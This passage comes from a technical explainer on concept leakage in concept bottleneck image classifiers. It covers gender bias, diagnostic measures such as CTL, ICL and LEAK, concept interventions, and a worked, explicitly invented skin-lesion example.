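| Hybrid model with full-correction loss | 4.31 |
| Hybrid model without it | 2.01 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, and the pattern was similar when he compared more or fewer weights. He asks why the well-trained hybrid model should not count as interpretable if the independent model does.

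The comparison shows that the full-correction loss led the label predictor to give its largest weights to named concepts, even though it had 522 units as inputs. It is weaker evidence of how closely the two models agree, because the 22 concepts belong to seven groups of mutually exclusive values, so a species should have no more than about seven of them. If each model's five largest weights fell at random among the same seven concepts, the two models would still share 3.6 of their top five on average.

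The comparison also ignores the smaller weights, and 500 of these can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five named concepts each contribute 1 to the scores for both crow and raven, and that every unnamed unit outputs 1 for a particular photograph, with a weight of 0.02 for raven and 0 for crow. The unnamed units then add 500 × 0.02 = 10 to the raven score and nothing to the crow score. The five largest weights all belong to named concepts, but the difference between the two scores comes entirely from the unnamed units. In the real model, the units' outputs are unconstrained, so a small weight can also multiply a large output. Some contributions may cancel out, and how much remains can't be calculated from the weights alone.

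Small contributions did add up in a model that Tong, Salaun and colleagues studied in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026). The model recognises what people are doing in photographs. The language model GPT-3 proposed its concepts, and CLIP, a model trained on images and text, scored each photograph against them. For one photograph of someone frying food, the largest contributions came from "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed, and the smallest 307 contributions together were about as large as the top eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 25 largest contributions for each action, the prediction changed to "cooking". This is a single photograph and all the concepts had names, but it shows that a sensible list of main reasons may not be enough to reproduce the prediction.

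### When the hidden reason is gender

An explanation that lists a stove, a kitchen and an oven suggests that the gender of the person in the photograph didn't affect the prediction. Tong and colleagues tested whether a concept bottleneck reduces gender bias, using 20,792 photographs of 200 actions. The more common gender for each action made up 61.5% of its photographs on average, so a model could use gender to help predict the action.

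Their measure, bias amplification, is how well the model's predicted actions reveal the person's gender, minus how well the true actions would reveal it if random errors made them as inaccurate as the predictions. The table also includes a version of the concept model that keeps only the highest concept scores for each image, and versions with adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second network can predict the gender from its output.

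| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Concept model | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Concept model, highest scores only | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Network without concepts, adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept model, highest scores only, adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The basic concept model reduced the bias only slightly. Most of its concepts are objects or places with no obvious connection to gender, such as "kettle" and "beach", so Tong and colleagues suspect that the concept scores leak information about gender. When they removed the concepts most associated with gender and retrained the model, fairness didn't improve. They hypothesize that the new model got the same information from the remaining scores. They also trained a model to predict gender from the concept scores. The strongest predictors included "a necktie"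 but also "clay" for men, and "a blouse" but also "a goal" for women.

These results don't establish leakage in the sense used here, because there are no true concept values for the photographs to compare with CLIP's scores. Clay might actually appear more often in photographs of men, in which case even perfect concept values would reveal gender. Other real correlations could also explain why retraining didn't help. Whether the cause is leakage or real correlations, a reader who sees no gendered concepts on the list can't conclude that the prediction is free of gender bias.

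The network without concepts was slightly more biased, which fits Espinosa Zarlenga's view that such shortcuts aren't specific to concept-based models. But his definition of benign leakage doesn't exclude these shortcuts. If gender helps to predict the action and no other feature provides the same information, a model that ignores gender does not achieve sufficiency. Leakage can therefore be benign for accuracy and corrections even when the model should not use the leaked information.

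## Telling the failures apart in a trained model

A trained model can have several of these failures at once, and each needs a different remedy. A researcher who has the images, the true concepts and the labels can tell the failures apart by testing the concept list without the model, measuring how much information the model's concept scores contain about the label and other concepts, and then correcting the model's predicted concepts.

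Suppose a hospital uses a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant from eight yes/no concepts, including "streaks" and "dots". Its developers trained the concept predictor and a linear label predictor jointly, with probabilities as concept scores. Half of the lesions are malignant. All the figures for this model are invented.

### Testing the concept list

The researcher first trains separate label predictors on the true concept values, starting with a linear one and moving to more flexible ones, as Parisini and colleagues recommend. She also trains an unrestricted network on the images to see how accurate a model can be without concepts.

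| Input | Label predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | linear | 74% |
| True concepts | small neural network | 81% |
| True concepts | large neural network | 81% |
| Images | unrestricted network | 90% |
| The hospital model's scores | its own linear predictor | 88% |

A more flexible label predictor raises accuracy from the true concepts by 7 points, so a linear rule is too simple for this task. Accuracy then levels off 9 points below the image network, however flexible the predictor is, which indicates that the concept list is incomplete. Eight yes/no concepts have only 256 combinations, so the researcher can confirm the limit with a lookup table that gives the most common diagnosis for each combination. The hospital model's 88% accuracy is above this limit, so the model must be leaking.

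A linear predictor alone would not have distinguished a missing concept from a label rule too complex for the predictor. On the synthetic TabularToy data, Parisini and colleagues' linear predictor reached 78.6% when a concept was missing and 68.7% when the concept list was complete but the rule was too complex.

The image network's accuracy is only a lower bound on how accurately the label can be predicted from the images, so a weak image network can hide incompleteness. In the robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues, an image network was right about 88% of the time, although a model given every feature of the robots could reach 99%.

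Annotations can distort the comparison in either direction. Random errors in the concept labels make a concept list look less complete than it is. Skirzyński and colleagues mark six of the ten most used datasets as having noisy labels. Assigning labels by class can make a list look more complete than it is, as in CUB, where the species-level vote gives every species its own profile.

### Measuring label information

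Makonnen and colleagues estimate how much information about the label the learned scores add to the true concepts. They use two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that also receives the learned scores. The difference between the classifiers' average log losses, where log loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the right label, estimates the label leakage of the whole bottleneck in bits.

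For the hospital model, suppose the loss is 0.62 bits from the true concepts alone, 0.42 bits with the scores added, and 0.36 bits with the image added instead. Label leakage is then 0.20 bits and incompleteness is 0.26 bits, so about three quarters of the information missing from the concepts has leaked into the scores.

The researcher then compares each score with its own concept, as CTL does. The true value of "streaks" carries 0.10 bits about the diagnosis, but its score carries 0.38 bits, an excess of 0.28 bits. No other score has an excess above 0.03 bits. A per-concept excess can come from label leakage or impurity, but this one is larger than the leakage of the whole bottleneck. The inequality derived earlier therefore implies that at least 0.08 bits of the information the score adds to the true value of "streaks" is about other named concepts.

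These estimates depend on the classifiers. An overconfident classifier has a high log loss even when its predictions are mostly right, so Makonnen and colleagues first rescale its probabilities to match how often it is correct. The estimates still varied with the type of classifier, the number of examples and concepts, and the noise in the data. A few were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable results.

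One way to check the leakage estimate for bias is to shuffle the sets of scores among images with the same true concepts. This removes any real leakage, so any leakage still measured is error.

Concept vectors also raise the problem noted earlier, that mutual information estimates have different biases for vectors and for single numbers. Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, and the error in this estimate depends on the number of dimensions. They therefore compare only vectors of the same size across models. This comparison can show that one model's vectors carry more label information than another's, but not how much of that information is excess.

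Even a perfect estimator can give a false alarm if the annotations are wrong. Suppose that wing colour alone determines which of two equally common species a bird belongs to, and that annotators get the colour wrong for 10% of birds at random. The annotated concept then carries only 0.53 bits about the species. A score that matches every bird's true wing colour carries 1 bit, so its greater accuracy appears as 0.47 bits of leakage.

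False negatives occur when the researcher measures the wrong part of the model. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated CTL and ICL for an energy-based concept bottleneck model, which predicts the label directly from an encoding of the image until a user corrects a concept. Its CTL was 0.002, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, and its ICL was zero. These figures come from one training run. The concept scores contained almost no excess information, but the label prediction didn't depend on them. The measurement therefore has to cover every input to the label predictor, including residual channels and vectors.

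### Measuring information about other concepts

To look for impurity, the researcher tests how well each score predicts every other concept and compares the result with how well the true concept value does. In the hospital model, the true value of "streaks" predicts "dots" with an AUC of 0.55, while the "streaks" score reaches 0.78. All the other pairs are close to their baselines. "Dots" is therefore one of the concepts that the "streaks" score reveals.

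This might not have shown up in a single summary score. Suppose the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) is 0.08 for the hospital model and 0.07 for an independently trained model with hard concepts, and that repeated runs of either vary by 0.03. The 0.01 gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so the OIS would not reveal the one large difference among the matrix's 64 entries.

Parisini and colleagues found both problems in practice. The OIS was above zero for hard models on every dataset, and about as high as for soft and logit models with substantial leakage, partly because it also counts information missing from inaccurate scores. The OIS also varied widely across repeated evaluations of the same model, because each evaluation trains new networks. The related Niche Impurity Score was high for hard models too, and it tended to fall as leakage rose. Researchers should therefore repeat the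 OIS evaluation, compare the result with that of a hard model, and look at the individual pairs before drawing a conclusion.

Parisini and colleagues call one model leakier than another only if its CTL and ICL are both clearly higher, or if one score is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other is lower, they draw no conclusion.

If the concept annotations are assigned by class, a low impurity score is weak evidence that the encoder detects the concepts, because an encoder that recognises the class and outputs that class's concept labels would also score low.

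### Correcting the concepts

Correcting the predicted concepts shows whether the label predictor uses the extra information. The researcher corrects each concept on its own, then corrects all of them in many random orders, because correcting a single concept may not reveal information spread over several scores.

Before that, she rounds the model's own scores to yes or no. This control, which Skirzyński and colleagues use, changes no answer, so any change in accuracy comes from losing the finer detail in the scores or from inserting unfamiliar values. The table shows their results for the robots they intervened on, in percentage points, averaged over several correction budgets.

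| Concepts and model | Own answers, rounded | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the label rule, ordinary bottleneck | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concepts from the label rule, concept embedding model | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Concepts labelled by CLIP, label-free bottleneck | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concepts written by a language model, label-free bottleneck | −7.8 | −7.8 |

Label-free bottlenecks use CLIP's scores in place of human annotations. In these models, supplying the true concept values did no better than supplying the models' own predictions. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models rely on leaked information that any intervention removes.

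The concept embedding model also lost 16 points from rounding, although using true concept values improved its performance. Skirzyński and colleagues intervened only where a correction was likely to change the prediction, so the model's predictions for those concepts were often uncertain. Rounding an uncertain prediction removes real uncertainty as well as leaked information. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than the first column alone.

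In the hospital model, rounding all eight scores lowers accuracy from 88% to 70%, and replacing them with the true values lowers it to 71%. Correcting "streaks" alone lowers accuracy from 88% to 73%, while correcting any other single concept changes it by at most one percentage point. When concepts are corrected in random orders, accuracy stays near 88% until "streaks" is corrected and then drops sharply.

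A poor response to concept corrections can have causes other than leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues tested ProbCBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions over vectors, on a task where 87.5% of the robots belonged to one class. The model always predicted that class, and up to three perfect corrections per robot barely changed its accuracy. The encoder could not recognise two of the three relevant concepts, so their learned "present" and "absent" vectors were nearly identical and correcting them had little effect.

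The corrections themselves may be poor. In the same benchmark, a language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. Correcting the ordinary bottleneck model with the expert's answers gave 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but using the language model's answers gave only 11%. The language model did no better than chance on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A test that uses imperfect corrections should therefore report their accuracy for each concept.

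### A verdict on the hospital model

The concept list is incomplete, the label predictor is too simple, and the "streaks" score encodes both information missing from the concept list and information about "dots". The easiest change is to replace the linear predictor with a small neural network, which removes one incentive for mixing concepts but doesn't add the missing ones to the list.

To find the missing concept, a dermatologist could compare lesions that have the same eight concept values but very different "streaks" scores. The decision trees of Ragkousis and Parbhoo can find such groups automatically. If the high-scoring lesions are larger, lesion size is a good candidate for a ninth concept. After adding it, the developers need to retrain the encoder and repeat the tests, since the old "streaks" score would still contain information about size.

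### When a vision-language model supplies the concepts

Most of these tests need true concept values, which are usually unavailable for bottlenecks built on vision-language models such as CLIP. Rounding the model's predicted concept values doesn't require them, but it can't distinguish leakage from uncertainty in the predictions. Researchers can instead test these models on datasets that people have already annotated with concepts.

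*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* does this with LEAK, the comparison of linear classifiers described earlier. For the first ℓ concepts, ranked from least to most correlated with the label, it measures the gap between the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

gap_ℓ = F1(predicted concepts 1 to ℓ) − F1(true concepts 1 to ℓ)

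LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(0, gap_ℓ) / (k · Z)

Here k is the number of concepts, and Z is 1 minus the average F1 score from the true concepts, which keeps LEAK between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two concepts, and the true values give F1 scores of 0.5 and 0.7 while the predicted values give 0.8 and 0.7. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, Z is 0.4, and LEAK is 0.3 / (2 × 0.4) = 0.375.

The paper tested five kinds of model on three tasks: finding a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D images, predicting a celebrity's gender from 39 concepts in CelebA, and identifying the bird species in CUB. All models used the concept names from the human annotations.

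| Source of concept labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA, asked about each concept | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scores used directly (LaBo) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, label-free bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

No label source consistently produced the most leakage. A model with low leakage can still perform poorly. The model trained on Grounding DINO's labels leaked little on Shapes3D, but its label predictions were close to random.

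On CelebA, the scores gave a better F1 than the true values even when the classifiers received all 39 concepts. That gap suggests label leakage, because no named concept was left out that could explain it. The gaps for shorter concept lists could also come from impurity. LLaVA's figure of 0.99 may simply be due to the prompt, which told it the image's class before asking about each concept. Its answers about lipstick or beards could have been based on the stated gender instead of the photograph.

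The near-zero values on CUB are only weak evidence against leakage. The species-level concepts determine the species, so predicted scores can hardly predict it better. A linear classifier can also miss information in non-linear combinations of the scores, as the paper acknowledges.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested a label-free bottleneck on 25 CUB species using the original per-photograph annotations. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when they corrected every concept, while the accuracy of a model trained on the human annotations rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. This was a single run on different annotations, but it shows that a label-free model can depend heavily on something other than the concept values, even on a dataset where LEAK is close to zero.

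### Benchmarks with a known answer

With real data, researchers can't be sure whether a surprising result comes from the model, the annotations or the test. The synthetic benchmarks of Skirzyński and colleagues generate labels from a known rule, so researchers can change one property of the data at a time. These properties include which concepts are listed, how finely they divide a feature, how many labels are wrong or missing, and who makes the corrections.

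To isolate the effect of a missing concept, Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on two concept lists. One included "pointed feet", which the label rule uses. The other replaced it with the six foot varieties seen in training, although the test robots had ten. For the 40% of test robots with an unseen variety, every foot concept on the second list was false, whether their feet were pointed or flat.

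With every concept corrected, the ordinary bottleneck model was correct for 77% of these robots using the second list and 91% using the first. For the other robots, it was correct for 92% and 93% respectively. The loss of accuracy was therefore almost entirely confined to the robots whose foot shape the second list could not express.

The benchmark also distinguishes information that a model contains from information it can use. A classifier trained on the concept embedding model's vectors for robots with unseen feet could distinguish pointed from flat feet with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on robots with unseen feet, depending on the training run. The vectors contained the missing concept, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use. A high estimate of leaked information therefore doesn't guarantee that the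 model benefits from it.

Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to transfer to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it, but warn that their simplified tasks may overstate accuracy on real data. Researchers can also use the benchmarks to check the diagnostic tests by removing a concept or adding label errors and seeing which measurements change.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

If the concept list is incomplete, the developers should add the missing concepts or, if nobody can supply them, add a residual channel trained so that the model still uses the named concepts. If a more flexible label predictor closes the gap on the true concepts, they should use it instead of the simple one.

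Developers can address label leakage by using a more constrained representation, such as probabilities or yes/no values instead of logits or vectors, and choosing a concept weight that minimises CTL and ICL. If they want to keep some leakage for the accuracy it adds, Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method restricts it to the groups of images that the yes/no concepts can't separate.

The remedy for impurity is an encoder that models how the concepts depend on one another, for example by predicting them in sequence. But Parisini and colleagues caution that this doesn't by itself prevent label leakage.
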